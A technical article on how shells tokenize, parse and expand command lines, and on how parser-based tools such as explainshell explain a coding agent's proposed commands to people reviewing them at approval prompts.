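# Parser-based explanation of shell commands for human review

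## How a shell reads a command line

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools. One of those tools is usually a shell, a program such as Bash that reads a line of text and starts the programs it names. The model only writes the text of a command. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model. The harness runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions, so it can let a command through, refuse it, or ask a person first.

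The person then sees an approval prompt, which shows the proposed command and lets them allow or reject it. Deciding well takes some knowledge of the shell, because command lines are dense, a single character can change which files a command touches, and the person did not write the line. Some tools therefore explain a command before it runs. A number of them do so without a language model. They parse the command line, look up or classify its parts by fixed rules, and display the result. The shell needs only the text for some of the steps that turn a command line into running programs, but other steps also depend on facts about the machine. A tool that has only the text cannot determine the results of those steps.

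### An example command

Suppose that a coding agent proposes this line:

```
find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete && curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt | sort -u > list.txt
```

The command line's author probably wanted to clean up and then update a list. `find` searches through the directory named in the variable `DIR` and deletes everything whose name ends in `.tmp`. If that succeeds, `curl` downloads a list from example.org, `sort` puts its lines in order and drops duplicates (`-u`), and the result goes into `list.txt` in the current directory. The options `-fsS` make `curl` treat an error from the web server as a failure and stay silent except for error messages. This interpretation is only probable, because the line contains neither a stated purpose nor the value of `DIR`.

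The line contains three simple commands, beginning with `find`, `curl` and `sort`. A simple command is the name of one program or built-in with its arguments, without operators such as `&&` or `|`. GNU, the project behind Bash, defines a built-in as a command that the shell implements internally; `cd` is an example. `curl` and `sort` form a pipeline, a series of commands joined by `|` in which each command's output becomes the next one's input. The `>` is a redirection, an instruction that sends output to a file or takes input from one. `$DIR` requires expansion, in which the shell replaces variables, wildcards and substitutions with their values before running a command.

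### Splitting the line and finding its structure

POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems, specifies the order in which a shell processes a command line. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard's chapter on the shell, lists seven steps, from reading the input to collecting the result. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, lists nearly the same seven.

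After reading the input, the shell splits the text into tokens, which are either words or operators. Spaces separate words, and so do characters such as `|`, `&` and `>`, with or without spaces around them. The example yields eleven words and three operators:

```
find   $DIR   -name   '*.tmp'   -delete   &&
curl   -fsS   https://example.org/list.txt   |
sort   -u   >   list.txt
```

The shell reads the longest operator it can, so it treats `&&` as one token rather than two `&` operators. A single `&` would start `find` in the background and run `curl` without waiting for the clean-up to finish.

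The shell doesn't substitute anything at this stage. The Open Group requires each token to contain exactly the characters in the input, so `$DIR` is still four characters long and `'*.tmp'` still has its quotation marks. Splitting depends only on the text, so any program that implements the rules gets the same fourteen tokens.

Aliases complicate this a little. An alias is a user's abbreviation for command text; a user might set `ls` to mean `ls -F`, for instance. When a word appears where a command name can and matches an alias, the shell replaces it with the alias's text. In the example command line, `find`, `curl` and `sort` are the words that could be aliases. The replacement text can contain operators as well as words, according to GNU's *Aliases*, so an alias can change the structure of a line and not just a command's options. Aliases are part of the running shell's state, so a reader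 can't tell from the command line alone whether a word is one. The problem is easy to overrate for coding agents, though.

Bash does not expand aliases in a non-interactive shell unless the `expand_aliases` option is on. A harness that starts a new Bash and passes it the command as a string usually gets a non-interactive shell.

Next the shell groups the tokens into commands. This step again needs only the text, once any aliases are in place, and its result is a nested structure that a parser can represent as a syntax tree. To read the example correctly, a person has to know that `|` binds more tightly than `&&`. In the grammar that The Open Group sets out, `&&` joins whole pipelines, so the shell treats the line as if it had these braces:

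```
find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete && { curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt | sort -u > list.txt; }
```

Someone who reads from left to right might group it differently:

```
{ find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete && curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt; } | sort -u > list.txt
```

The difference matters when `find` fails, for example because the directory does not exist. With the correct grouping, the shell skips the whole pipeline and leaves any existing `list.txt` unchanged. With the mistaken grouping, `sort` would still run, and `list.txt` would end up empty. The redirection belongs to `sort`, the simple command that contains it, so it does not capture anything that `find` prints.

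The shell's grammar does not cover what a program does with its arguments. This matters for wrapper commands such as `sudo`, `env` and `xargs`, which run another command given in their arguments. The shell parses `sudo apt update` as one simple command named `sudo`, with `apt` and `update` as its arguments. A tool needs a separate rule for `sudo` to identify `apt` as a command that `sudo` will run.

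Proposals can also be much longer than the example. In *The Bourne-Again Shell*, Ramey describes a shell as a fairly rich programming language, with conditionals, loops and named functions. The shell runs each complete command in a multi-line script before it splits the next one into tokens, so an alias defined on one line can change how the shell parses a later line. A tool that parses the whole script in advance does not follow this order.

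Shells differ in how they interpret some commands. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes a formal model of the shell that also runs as a working shell. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" that bear on the shell in the edition of the POSIX standard they used. Bash, dash and zsh can differ at these points, so an explanation tool's parser should match the shell that will run the command.

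### Expansion and quoting

The shell replaces `$DIR` with its value only at this point. The Open Group prescribes the order of the steps. The shell first replaces a leading `~` with a home directory, variables with their values, arithmetic expressions with their results, and command substitutions such as `$(date)` with the output of the command inside. It then splits the results into separate words, matches wildcards against the names of existing files, and removes the quotation marks.

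The shell performs these expansions immediately before it runs each command, not when it parses the line. In a list joined by `&&`, it expands a command only if it is going to run it. If the author had written the web address as a variable, the shell would look up its value after `find` had finished deleting. Expansion therefore depends on the machine's state, namely the values of variables and the names of files, and a command substitution also requires running another program.

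Quotation marks limit expansion, and single quotes prevent it entirely. In `'*.tmp'`, they stop the shell from matching the asterisk against files in the current directory, so `find` receives the pattern itself and applies it in every directory it visits. Without the quotes, if `a.tmp` were the only matching file in the current directory, `find` would receive the name `a.tmp` and search only for that.

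Double quotes are weaker. Inside them the shell still replaces a variable by its value, but it keeps the result in one piece and does not treat it as a wildcard. For a plain directory name, `$DIR` and `"$DIR"` come to the same thing. For other values they do not, as this table shows for a shell with default settings:

| Value of `DIR` | `$DIR` gives `find` | `"$DIR"` gives `find` |
| --- | --- | --- |
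| `build` | `build` | `build` |
| `old builds` | two arguments, `old` and `builds` | one argument, `old builds` |
| `build*`, where `build1` and `build2` exist | two arguments, `build1` and `build2` | one argument, `build*` |
| empty or unset | no argument at all | one empty argument |

The last row shows the serious problem. GNU specifies that Bash removes an unquoted argument that expands to nothing but keeps a quoted one as an empty string. The GNU version of `find` searches the current directory when it receives no starting point. If `DIR` has no value, the proposed command would therefore delete `.tmp` files from the shell's current directory. If the command used `"$DIR"` instead, `find` would receive an empty path and report an error, and the shell would also skip the download.

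Greenberg and Blatt regard this as a general hazard of the language, because expansion can easily produce too many or too few arguments for a command, which then acts on them immediately. They cite a script from the games platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding of expansion.

### Redirection and execution

According to the standard and the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, the shell sets up redirections after it expands the words of a simple command. For `> list.txt`, the shell opens the file for writing, creating an empty file if none exists and discarding the contents of an existing one. If the `noclobber` option is set, redirecting to an existing file fails instead. The shell handles the redirection itself, so `sort` receives only `-u`, not the `>` or the file name.

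So `list.txt` is already empty when `sort` starts. If the download fails before any data arrives, `sort` reads and writes nothing, and the old list is lost. Every command returns an exit status, a number that is zero for success. A pipeline normally takes its exit status from its last command, so this one still counts as a success, because `sort` succeeds on empty input. With the `pipefail` option set, the pipeline would fail if `curl` failed.

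The text shows that the shell will open a file named `list.txt`. To tell which file that is and whether any data will be lost, a reader also needs to know the current directory and what, if anything, the file already contains.

Last, the shell works out what each name refers to and starts the programs. According to The Open Group, the shell looks up a name without a slash first among a small set of special built-ins, then among the functions defined in the current shell. It finds most programs in the directories listed in the variable `PATH`. The name `find` ordinarily refers to the standard program on disk, but a function or a program with the same name in an earlier `PATH` directory can take its place. For the pipeline, the shell connects the output of `curl` to the input of `sort`.

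Greenberg and Blatt list the state that a shell has to track, which includes variables, functions, aliases, options and the current directory. A shell can split and group a command line without knowing this state, the files on disk or the installed programs, but it needs some of this information for alias replacement, expansion, redirection and starting programs.

### Mechanically derived explanations

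A tool that explains a command from its text uses the tokens, their grouping and any reference data its makers supply, such as manual pages or a table of commands that delete files. Its explanation is mechanically derived if the same command and reference data always give the same output, and if a reader can trace each statement to a word or operator (such as `&&`) in the command.

For `sort -u`, a tool with a stored copy of the manual page for `sort` always displays the same entry for `-u`, and a reader who doubts the entry can open the page. If a new edition of the page changes the wording, the explanation changes too, and anyone can check why. For `$DIR`, the tool can state only that the shell will insert the value of a variable. An explanation can still be wrong, since a wrong entry in a table produces the same wrong label every time, but people can trace the mistake to that entry and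 repair it.

A language model generates a new explanation for each request, so the wording and sometimes the content can differ between runs, and no fixed rule links each sentence to the word in the command that it describes. However, the explanation can include a guess at the purpose of the whole line, which the manual entries for `find`, `curl` and `sort` do not contain.

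## Parsing a command into a syntax tree

A parser reads the text of a command line, without running it, and returns its syntax tree. The example command has this tree:

- list joined by `&&`
  - simple command
    - name: `find`
    - argument: `$DIR`
      - variable: `DIR`
    - argument: `-name`
    - argument: `'*.tmp'`
      - single-quoted text: `*.tmp`
    - argument: `-delete`
  - pipeline joined by `|`
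    - simple command
      - name: `curl`
      - argument: `-fsS`
      - argument: `https://example.org/list.txt`
    - simple command
      - name: `sort`
      - argument: `-u`
      - redirection: `>`
        - target: `list.txt`

All eleven words are in the tree, and the three operators are now nodes that contain other nodes.

A program can read facts off a tree that are hard to get from the text. For example, searching the text for `>` to find the files that the shell will open for writing also matches `grep '>' notes.txt`, which only reads a file. In the tree of that command, the `>` is part of a quoted word, and there is no redirection node. *safecmd*, a Python package that checks commands before it runs them, works from the tree. It calls shfmt, a shell script formatter with its own parser, and gets the tree as JSON, a text format for nested data. It then walks the tree to collect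 the commands, including those inside pipelines and substitutions, and the targets of output redirections. On the example, a walk like this finds `find`, `curl`, `sort` and `list.txt`.

Trees differ in how much detail they keep. Morbig, a research parser for POSIX shell scripts, returns a concrete syntax tree, with one node for every grammar rule that the parser applied. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017), in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, draw the one for `CC=gcc make -C . | grep 'error'`, and about ten levels lie between its root and the word `make`. An abstract syntax tree leaves out the levels that carry no information. *rable*, a Bash parser, prints the abstract tree of `echo hello | grep h` as nested lists:

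```
(pipe (command (word "echo") (word "hello")) (command (word "grep") (word "h")))
```

An abstract syntax tree is enough to explain a command if it also records where each node begins and ends in the text, so the tool can highlight the characters it is explaining.

### What a complete grammar contains

The example uses a small part of the language. Smoosh, Greenberg and Blatt's formal model of the shell, compactly defines everything a tree can contain, including fourteen forms of command. The basic form is the simple command, which consists of variable assignments, words and redirections. The other thirteen, which contain further commands, are pipelines, sequences with `;`, `&&` and `||`, negation, background commands, subshells, redirections that apply to a whole group, `while` and `for` loops, `if`, `case` and function definitions.

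In Smoosh, a word is itself a sequence of plain text, separators and five kinds of "control code": `~` for a home directory, variables, command substitutions, arithmetic and double-quoted parts. Variables come in several forms. For example, `${DIR:-build}` stands for the value of `DIR`, or for `build` if `DIR` is unset or empty.

A command contains words, and a word can contain a command substitution, which contains another command. The definitions of "command" and "word" therefore refer to each other. A parser that handles `&&` and `|` correctly but treats words as plain strings will miss whole commands, such as the `date` in `echo $(date)`.

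Smoosh's syntax tree is designed for running commands, so it omits some details that an explanation needs. The parser rewrites `until` loops as `while` loops, but a reviewer who sees `until` needs an explanation of `until`. The parser also resolves single quotes before it builds the tree, even though the quotes around `*.tmp` change what `find` receives. Smoosh has no node for an unquoted asterisk, because the shell looks for wildcards only after it expands variables. A tool that points out wildcards therefore has to search the unquoted text for them itself.

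### Why shell grammar is hard to parse

Parsers for most programming languages work in two passes, first splitting the text into tokens and then grouping them. Jeannerod and colleagues found that this design fails for the shell. A separate first pass can split a command into words and operators, but the role of a word depends on its position. In `for f in a b; do echo $f; done`, the words `for`, `in`, `do` and `done` are reserved words that mark the parts of the loop. In `echo done`, `done` is an ordinary argument. `CC=gcc make` sets a variable for one run of `make`, while `make CC=gcc` passes `CC=gcc` to `make` as an argument.

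When a word could be reserved, Morbig first tries to parse it as a reserved word. If that would cause a syntax error at that position, Morbig treats it as an ordinary word. The meaning of a line break also depends on context. It can end a command or the list of values in a `for` loop, but after a backslash it only continues the line, and after a comment it may have no function.

Here-documents cause a different problem. A here-document is a block of text inside a script that a command reads as its input:

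```
cat <<EOF | sort > names.txt
Kim
Ana
EOF
```

The first `EOF` signals that text follows, but the rest of its line still belongs to the command. The parser has to store the marker, finish the line, read the text up to the second `EOF` and then go back and attach it to `cat`. *How to Parse Here Documents* (2016), from the blog of the Oils shell project, gives an example from the scripts of the version-control system Git and describes an algorithm for parsing such cases. The project's shell, OSH, parsed millions of lines with that algorithm over more than a year. *Correction* (2017) reports that OSH's author then constructed here-documents that every other shell could parse but OSH could not, so a parser can have a long record of successful parses and still fail on valid input.

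Substitutions can nest whole programs inside a word. In `echo "Backup of $(basename "$(pwd)")"`, the second double quotation mark opens a new quotation inside the substitution rather than closing the first. A parser must track the nesting depth to find the end of the word. Regular expressions are usually used to split text into tokens, but a regular expression in the strict sense cannot track arbitrary depth.

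No authoritative shell grammar exists in a form that tools can simply load. The POSIX standard prints a grammar in the notation of Yacc, a program that generates parsers, and adds nine rules in prose that Yacc cannot express. The shells don't use this grammar directly either. According to Jeannerod and colleagues, dash has 1,569 lines of hand-written C for parsing, and Bash has a different grammar with roughly 5,000 further lines of C around it. Independent parsers are mostly reconstructed from documents. For example, the references for tree-sitter-bash are the Bash manual page, the POSIX text and another independent parser, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects.

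Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018) explain in *Morbig* that they wrote a new parser because they found the low-level code of existing ones hard to compare with the standard and therefore hard to trust. Morbig copies the standard's grammar rules and, in the 2017 version, needed only about 250 lines of additional code. In a test on 31,521 scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs when it installs or removes software, Morbig parsed 31,484 (99.88%). Jeannerod and colleagues point out that this result does not show whether the trees are correct. In their talk *Parsing [S]hell*, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018) said they did not yet trust Morbig. Morbig accepts aliases only outside loops and conditionals, because in general a parser cannot resolve them without running the script.

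Shells also mishandle some scripts. Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024), in *ShellFuzzer*, generated scripts that were valid or invalid by construction and found eight previously unknown bugs in the shell mksh, not all of which concerned syntax.

### Parsers in use

Tools that explain or check commands use quite different kinds of parser:

| Parser | What it returns | What happens with input it cannot parse |
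| --- | --- | --- |
| shell-quote | a flat list of strings and operators | usually returns a list anyway, because it has no grammar to check |
| GitHub's command splitter | a list of command names | returns the names it found, or an empty list |
| bashlex | a syntax tree with text positions | raises an error |
| tree-sitter-bash | a syntax tree | returns a tree with the errors marked |
| shfmt | a syntax tree, as JSON on request | by default, reports an error and stops |
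| ShellCheck | warnings; the tree stays internal | reports a parse error and skips its other checks |
| Morbig | a concrete syntax tree, as JSON | reports an error |

shell-quote, a JavaScript package, is a plain tokenizer. It turns the example into a list of fourteen items. It drops the quotation marks, and it replaces `$DIR` with a value that the calling program supplies, or with an empty string if there is none. The list does not record that `|` binds more tightly than `&&`. An explanation built on it could name the parts of the command but could not tell a reviewer what the shell skips when `find` fails.

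GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft from July 2026, describes a splitter that does only slightly more. It cuts the text at operators and line breaks outside quotation marks and substitutions, and takes the first suitable word of each piece as a command name. From the example it gets `find`, `curl` and `sort`, but not `list.txt`. From `echo $(date)` it gets only `echo`. GitHub says that the splitter is not a full shell parser and that its output does not prove a command safe.

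bashlex is a Python port of the parser inside Bash, and explainshell, a website that explains commands, uses it. ShellCheck, which looks for mistakes in shell scripts, has a parser of its own that serves its warnings. tree-sitter-bash belongs to tree-sitter, a family of parsers for text editors. An editor has to colour a script while someone is still typing it, so these parsers must return something useful for text that is incomplete.

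### Stopping with an error or recovering

Suppose the agent forgets the closing quotation mark after `*.tmp`. Bash looks for it until the end of the text, then reports a syntax error and runs nothing. bashlex, shfmt, ShellCheck and Morbig also report an error, so a tool that uses one of them can tell the reviewer only that it has no explanation. tree-sitter-bash still returns a tree, and parts of that tree can look like a normal `find` command. The usage example in *Crate tree_sitter_bash* therefore calls `has_error()` on the result. A tool that omits this check could describe a command that the shell would reject.

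That mistake wastes the reviewer's time but does no damage. It is worse when the tool's parser has no rule for syntax that Bash accepts, because Bash still runs the whole command. If the parser recovers from the error and the tool explains only the parts that parsed, the reviewer may read about a download but not about the deletion next to it.

Stopping is the safer default because a reviewer can see that an explanation is missing but can't see a gap inside one. However, one unusual construct in a fifty-line script then removes the explanation of the other forty-nine lines, and the reviewer has to read the whole script unaided. A tool can reasonably recover if it marks the unparsed text as unexplained where it appears and makes no claim about the whole command, such as that it only reads files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is stricter in its command summaries. Since March 2026 it has shown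 the whole command as unknown if any part is, according to a code change by OpenAI. GitHub requires a program that uses its splitter to refuse a command when the splitter finds no command name and no rule covers the full text.

Neither approach helps when a parser misreads a construct without detecting an error. OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* documents an example in a change from December 2025. Codex's hand-written parser for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, had no rule for `@(...)`, which can contain further commands, and treated it as an ordinary word. Codex could therefore classify a line as safe without examining the commands in the parentheses.

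For Bash and Zsh, Codex uses tree-sitter-bash. OpenAI found no independent PowerShell parser of comparable quality, so Codex now runs a small PowerShell script that parses the proposed command with PowerShell itself and returns the tree. This removes most of the risk that the parser and the shell interpret a command differently. PowerShell must be installed, but it already is on any machine about to run PowerShell commands. Bash has no equivalent, since `bash -n` checks a script's syntax without running it but does not print a tree.

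### Commands that a second shell parses

Some commands contain another command line as a string. The first shell parses `bash -c 'ls | wc -l'` as one simple command named `bash` with two arguments. The new Bash process then parses the second argument as a pipeline. An explanation tool has to remove the outer quotation marks exactly as the first shell would, then parse the resulting string as a command line.

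If the inner command is in single quotes, the tool can parse it from the text alone. Double quotes are harder because the first shell expands variables inside them. For example, `bash -c "cd build && echo $PWD"` prints the directory the user started in, because the first shell replaces `$PWD` before the second one runs `cd`. In such cases, the tool cannot know the full text that the second shell will parse.

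A command can also lose its quotation marks when one shell passes it to another. Suppose the example had used `"*.tmp"`, and a program then placed the whole line inside `bash -c "..."`. The quotation mark before the asterisk would end the outer string, the first shell would remove the marks, and the second shell would receive an unquoted `*.tmp` and treat it as a wildcard.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a second parse breaks. Its 56 tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing a file with exact contents, editing JSON or making a Git commit. Each family has one version with harmless text and three with difficult text, such as quotation marks, dollar signs or line breaks. A model answers with a single Bash program. The benchmark runs it in a fresh directory and checks the resulting files, arguments or Git history, so any program that produces the right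 state passes.

They then ran each stored answer a second time, inserted without escaping into `bash -c "..."`. Because the answers were unchanged, any difference in outcome came from the added parser. The success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points for all eight model configurations. Of the 415 answers that had worked when run directly, 123 still worked. Even on the harmless tasks, the success rate fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models also use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands.

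In another condition, one sentence in the prompt told the model about the extra parser. Six configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, while one gained nothing and one did slightly worse. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show that these models were writing for a particular path:

| GPT-5.6 Sol's answer | Run directly | Run through the added parser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| written for direct execution | 94.6% | 30.4% |
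| written for the added parser | 55.4% | 91.1% |

When the harness escaped the answer correctly before inserting it, all 448 runs (eight configurations with 56 tasks each) ended exactly as they had without the extra parser. The damage therefore comes from careless insertion rather than from nesting itself. Li and colleagues chose tasks that stress quotation, so their figures do not measure how often agents meet the problem in practice. The setup is still realistic, because sending the answers through a real `ssh` connection, which passes a string to a shell at the other end, produced the same losses for seven configurations and differed by one task for the eighth.

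The second row of the table matters as much as the first for an explanation tool, because the same text can be right for one path and wrong for another. Parsing the text alone does not show which path it will take. ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the answers that failed solely because of the added parser, since each was a well-formed command by itself.

A tool therefore has to parse the string that the final shell receives, and harnesses differ in how they deliver it. Li and colleagues inspected the code of six agent systems. Codex passes the command as a string to a new shell, SWE-agent sends it to a Bash session that stays open, and AutoGen writes generated code to a temporary file. The part of OpenHands they examined splits the command into arguments and starts it without a shell. If a harness ran the example that way, `find` would receive `&&`, `curl` and everything after them as arguments.

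## Matching each word to its manual page: explainshell

The syntax tree records that `-delete` is an argument of `find`, but not what `-delete` does. A reader can look that up by running `man find`, which displays the manual page for `find`, a reference text that comes with the program. Manual pages date from 1971, according to Linux Magazine's *A More Modern Man Page*, and their first readers were a small group of experts. They are thorough and often long. For the example command, a reviewer would have to open the pages for `find`, `curl`, `sort` and Bash and pick out the few relevant lines in each.

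explainshell automates this lookup. Idan Kamara created its repository in August 2013, according to Ecosyste.ms, and also runs it as a public website. A user pastes in a command line, and the site shows it together with the relevant extracts from the manual pages. As LinuxLinks' *explainshell* describes, pointing at a part of the command highlights the matching extract. wiert.me's *explainshell.com* (2021) attributes the quality of the result to the fact that explainshell parses both the command line and the manual pages.

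explainshell prepares its manual pages in advance and can now use a language model to do so, but it does not run one when a user enters a command.

### Finding the options on a manual page

The hard part of the preparation is finding where each option begins and ends. Authors write manual pages in roff, a typesetting language from the early years of Unix. Roff has macros, or formatting commands, for indented paragraphs with labels, and most pages list their options that way. But authors use the same macros for lists of exit codes or file names, and some produce the layout by hand.

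Kamara first treated this as a classification problem. According to an older README of explainshell, a reader component converted each page to HTML, and a classifier trained on 994 examples estimated whether each paragraph contained options. An extractor then searched the selected paragraphs for option names. In the README's log for the `echo` page, which is short and regular, the classifier picked out five paragraphs, for `-n`, `-e`, `-E`, `--help` and `--version`, each with a score above 0.99. makandra's *Ever wanted man pages that actually help?* reproduces a description of the site in which Kamara acknowledges errors, especially on pages with a non-standard layout.

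By 2026 the project had replaced the classifier. The current explainshell README lists two ways of finding options, reading the roff macros directly and using a language model. SourcePulse's *explainshell by idank* describes the macros as the fast method and the model as the accurate one, although the README's instructions for processing a page now cover only the model. explainshell converts the page to Markdown, a plain-text format with light markup, and sends it to the model. The model returns line ranges rather than writing a description, and explainshell extracts those lines from the page and stores them.

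| | Original version | Version of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual page converted to | HTML | Markdown |
| Options found by | a trained paragraph classifier | roff macros or a language model |
| Text shown to the user | extracts from the page | extracts from the page |
| Database | MongoDB | SQLite |

Explainshell also changed its command-line parser and now uses bashlex. According to its earliest README, the project began with its own parser, which did not support command substitutions such as `$(date)` in `echo $(date)`.

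### What cutting text out prevents

According to the current README, hallucinations, meaning text that a model makes up, are "structurally impossible" in this design. This is true of the wording, because the model can only point to lines in the manual page. It cannot add a sentence to the entry for `-delete` that the page's author did not write. The old classifier had the same property, since it also only selected paragraphs. The language model presumably handles unusual layouts better.

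A wrong choice of lines can still mislead a reader. The GNU manual's entry for `-delete` has a definition followed by a warning that `find` will try to delete everything below the starting point if `-delete` comes first. If the model's range stops a few lines early, explainshell keeps the definition without the warning. A range that runs too long includes part of the next entry, and an option the model misses has no entry in explainshell.

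The database must also record which option each extract belongs to. If that link is wrong, the user reads a false explanation in the manual's own words, which is probably more convincing than an invented one. The README of mandible, a tool that turns programs' help text into a browsable outline, ranks this kind of failure as most important because a well-formed but wrong parse looks exactly like a correct one. mandible therefore lets the user display the original help text for whatever they have selected. A tool for reviewers could similarly link each extract to its place on the full manual page.

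explainshell's developers do test the extraction. Before and after a change to the model-based extractor, they can run it on a default set of 12 pages and compare the results. The README warns that the results vary somewhat between runs. This matters less to a reviewer than it might seem, because the variation ends once the extracts are in the database. Two people who enter the same command against the same copy of the database, with the same version of the matcher, get the same explanation, so it still counts as mechanically derived.

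Errors in a manual page carry over into explainshell's explanation. In *Error in generated man page*, a thread on the Swift programming language's forum, a user compares a dice-rolling program's help text with its software-generated manual page. The page listed a `help` subcommand that the program does not have, so explainshell could process this page perfectly and still explain a subcommand that doesn't exist. One participant at first thought the page was more accurate than the help text.

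### From a command to an entry

When a user enters a command, explainshell parses it with bashlex, and a component called the matcher walks through the resulting tree. For each simple command, the matcher checks whether the database covers the program. If so, it tries to match each remaining word to a known option. The text positions in the tree let it attach each manual page extract to the right words.

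A table in explainshell's database maps command names to manual pages. Several names can map to the same page, and each mapping has a score that indicates which page to prefer. The database stores each page under a path such as `ubuntu/26.04/1/tar.1.gz`, which gives the distribution, release and manual section, so a query can be limited to the release that a machine runs.

Programs like Git have a separate manual page for each subcommand, so the table also contains two-word names, such as `git commit` for the page `git-commit`. explainshell needs the right page because the same option letter can have different meanings before and after the subcommand. `git -C site status` runs Git as if the user had started it in the directory `site`, while `git commit -C HEAD` reuses the message of the latest commit. The README does not document what happens in `git -C site commit`, where an option and its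 value separate the two words of the name.

**Bundled flags.** Many programs let users combine single-letter options, so `curl -fsS` means `curl -f -s -S`. explainshell-cli's *explainshell cli*, the README of a command-line client, shows separate explanations for `-l` and `-a` in the output for `ls -la`. `find` does not follow this convention, and its `-delete` is a single option. A matcher must therefore try the whole word before splitting it. If the extractor had missed `-delete`, a matcher that then split the word could match its first letter to `-d`, a harmless GNU `find` option that only changes the order of the search.

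In `-name '*.tmp'`, the pattern is the value of `-name`. The shell's grammar doesn't show this, so the matcher needs the manual page to identify `-name` as an option that takes a value. Without that information, it can mistake an output file for an input file. `sort -u list.txt` reads `list.txt`, but `sort -o list.txt names.txt` overwrites it, because `-o` takes the name of the output file. A value can also be attached to its option, as in `head -n20`, which a matcher should not split into `-n`, `-2` and `-0`. The README gives no rules for handling option values.

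**Wrapper commands.** The README also does not explain how explainshell handles `sudo apt update`. A matcher that followed only the documented steps would look for `apt` and `update` among the options of `sudo` and find neither. It would need a separate rule for `sudo`, and it would also have to find where the inner command starts. In `sudo -u www-data ls`, `www-data` is a user name and the inner command is `ls`. The database stores "behavioral flags" for each page, which would be a natural way to mark wrappers, but the README does not define these flags.

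The matcher treats the shell operators `&&` and `|` separately from programs because the shell interprets them itself. Their explanation has to come from the shell's documentation rather than the manual page for a program such as `find` or `curl`.

**Words with no match.** Most command lines contain words that no manual page could list, such as file names and web addresses. A missing explanation for `names.txt` is normal, but a missing explanation for an option means that the tool has missed something the program will act on, so a reviewer needs to be able to tell the two apart. Some options don't start with a hyphen. In November 2023, a user noted in explainshell's *Issues*, the project's list of reported problems, that explainshell didn't handle `less` arguments that begin with a plus sign. An everyday example is `less +F app.log`, which shows new lines as a program adds them to the log.

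Another report, from August 2023, quotes an error message about unsupported "pattern" constructs. Bash's grammar uses `pattern` for the part of a `case` statement that introduces each branch. The parser fails before explainshell looks up any words, so the user gets no explanation even for words that have database entries.

### The example, word by word

If every lookup succeeds, explainshell explains the example command roughly as follows. The text below shortens the entries in the GNU, curl and Bash manuals.

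| Part of the command | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| `find` | searches for files in a directory hierarchy |
| `$DIR` | no option entry; at best, "starting point" |
| `-name '*.tmp'` | tests whether the file's name, without its directory, matches the pattern |
| `-delete` | deletes files or directories; true if the removal succeeded |
| `&&` | runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded |
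| `curl` | transfers data from or to a server |
| `-f` | fails on server errors instead of returning the error page |
| `-s` | hides the progress meter and error messages |
| `-S` | together with `-s`, shows an error message if `curl` fails |
| `https://example.org/list.txt` | no option entry; at best, "URL" |
| pipe symbol | connects the output of one command to the input of the next |
| `sort` | sorts lines of text |
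| `-u` | without `-c`, keeps only the first of several equal lines; with `-c`, checks for strict ordering |
| `> list.txt` | sends the output to a file |

This explanation helps readers who do not know `find`. Few people could guess the meaning of `-fsS`, though `-delete` is easy to understand. The explanation also corrects the likely misreading that `-delete` removes only files. It removes directories too, so the command would delete an empty directory called `cache.tmp`.

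The explanation does not identify the files that the command will delete. The entry for `-delete` is the same whether `DIR` holds a build directory with two temporary files or a home directory with thousands. The explanation also does not mention that an empty `DIR` would make `find` search the current directory. Arch Linux's *FIND(1)*, a copy of the GNU page, gives this default in the general description at the top, not in the entry for any option, so a tool that shows only the entries for the words in the command will omit it.

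### Options that depend on each other

The table lists `-name` and `-delete` separately, so it doesn't show that `-name` determines which files `-delete` reaches. `find` treats its tests and actions as one expression and joins them with "and" when no operator is given, according to Binghamton University's *find guide clarus*. According to Arch Linux, `find` evaluates the expression from left to right and moves on to the next file as soon as the outcome is known. For a file called `notes.txt`, the test `-name '*.tmp'` is false, so `find` does not run `-delete`.

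Now suppose that the author had put the same words in a different order:

```
find $DIR -delete -name '*.tmp'
```

If `-delete` came before the name test, `find` would delete each file before checking its name, so it would try to remove everything under the starting point. A word-by-word explanation would show the same entries as for the correct command, only in a different order. The warning in the `-delete` entry covers this case, provided the extractor kept it, but it would also appear with the correct command, so the reader would have to work out whether it applies.

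Less dangerous interactions are common. In `curl`, `-s` hides error messages and `-S` brings them back. The entry for `sort -u` describes one behaviour with `-c` and another without it, so the reader must check whether `-c` is present. A sort key changes `-u` again: `sort -u -k1,1 names.txt` keeps one line for each distinct first field, so it can drop lines that differ in later fields. In `cp -n -f draft.txt final.txt`, GNU `cp` ignores `-f`, but a reader who sees only the entry for `-f` would expect it to force the copy.

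Manual pages often document these dependencies, so a tool could detect some of them by checking whether an option mentioned in another option's entry also appears in the command. For `curl -fsS`, it could highlight `-s` and `-S` together. This would not work for word order in `find`, which needs a rule written for that program. Pipes are harder still, because each page describes one program and none covers what `curl` and `sort` do together.

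### Pages for another version of the program

The stored page may not match the program on the machine. The `find` that comes with a Mac requires a starting point, so the example would stop with an error if `DIR` were unset. According to the GNU page, `find` would search the current directory instead, so a reviewer on a Mac who relied on that page would expect a deletion that cannot happen. The mismatch would be more serious if the page described a safer program than the installed one.

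Differences between releases are usually smaller. According to Debian's manual page for `find`, the command's debugging options may not stay compatible from one release to the next. Ubuntu publishes a separate set of pages for each supported release, from 18.04 onwards. Stored copies go out of date quickly, at least on distributions that update continuously. Arch Linux's manual-page site logged 3,962 page updates over five days in July 2026. Many of these probably made no noticeable change, since a distribution can rebuild a package without changing its documentation.

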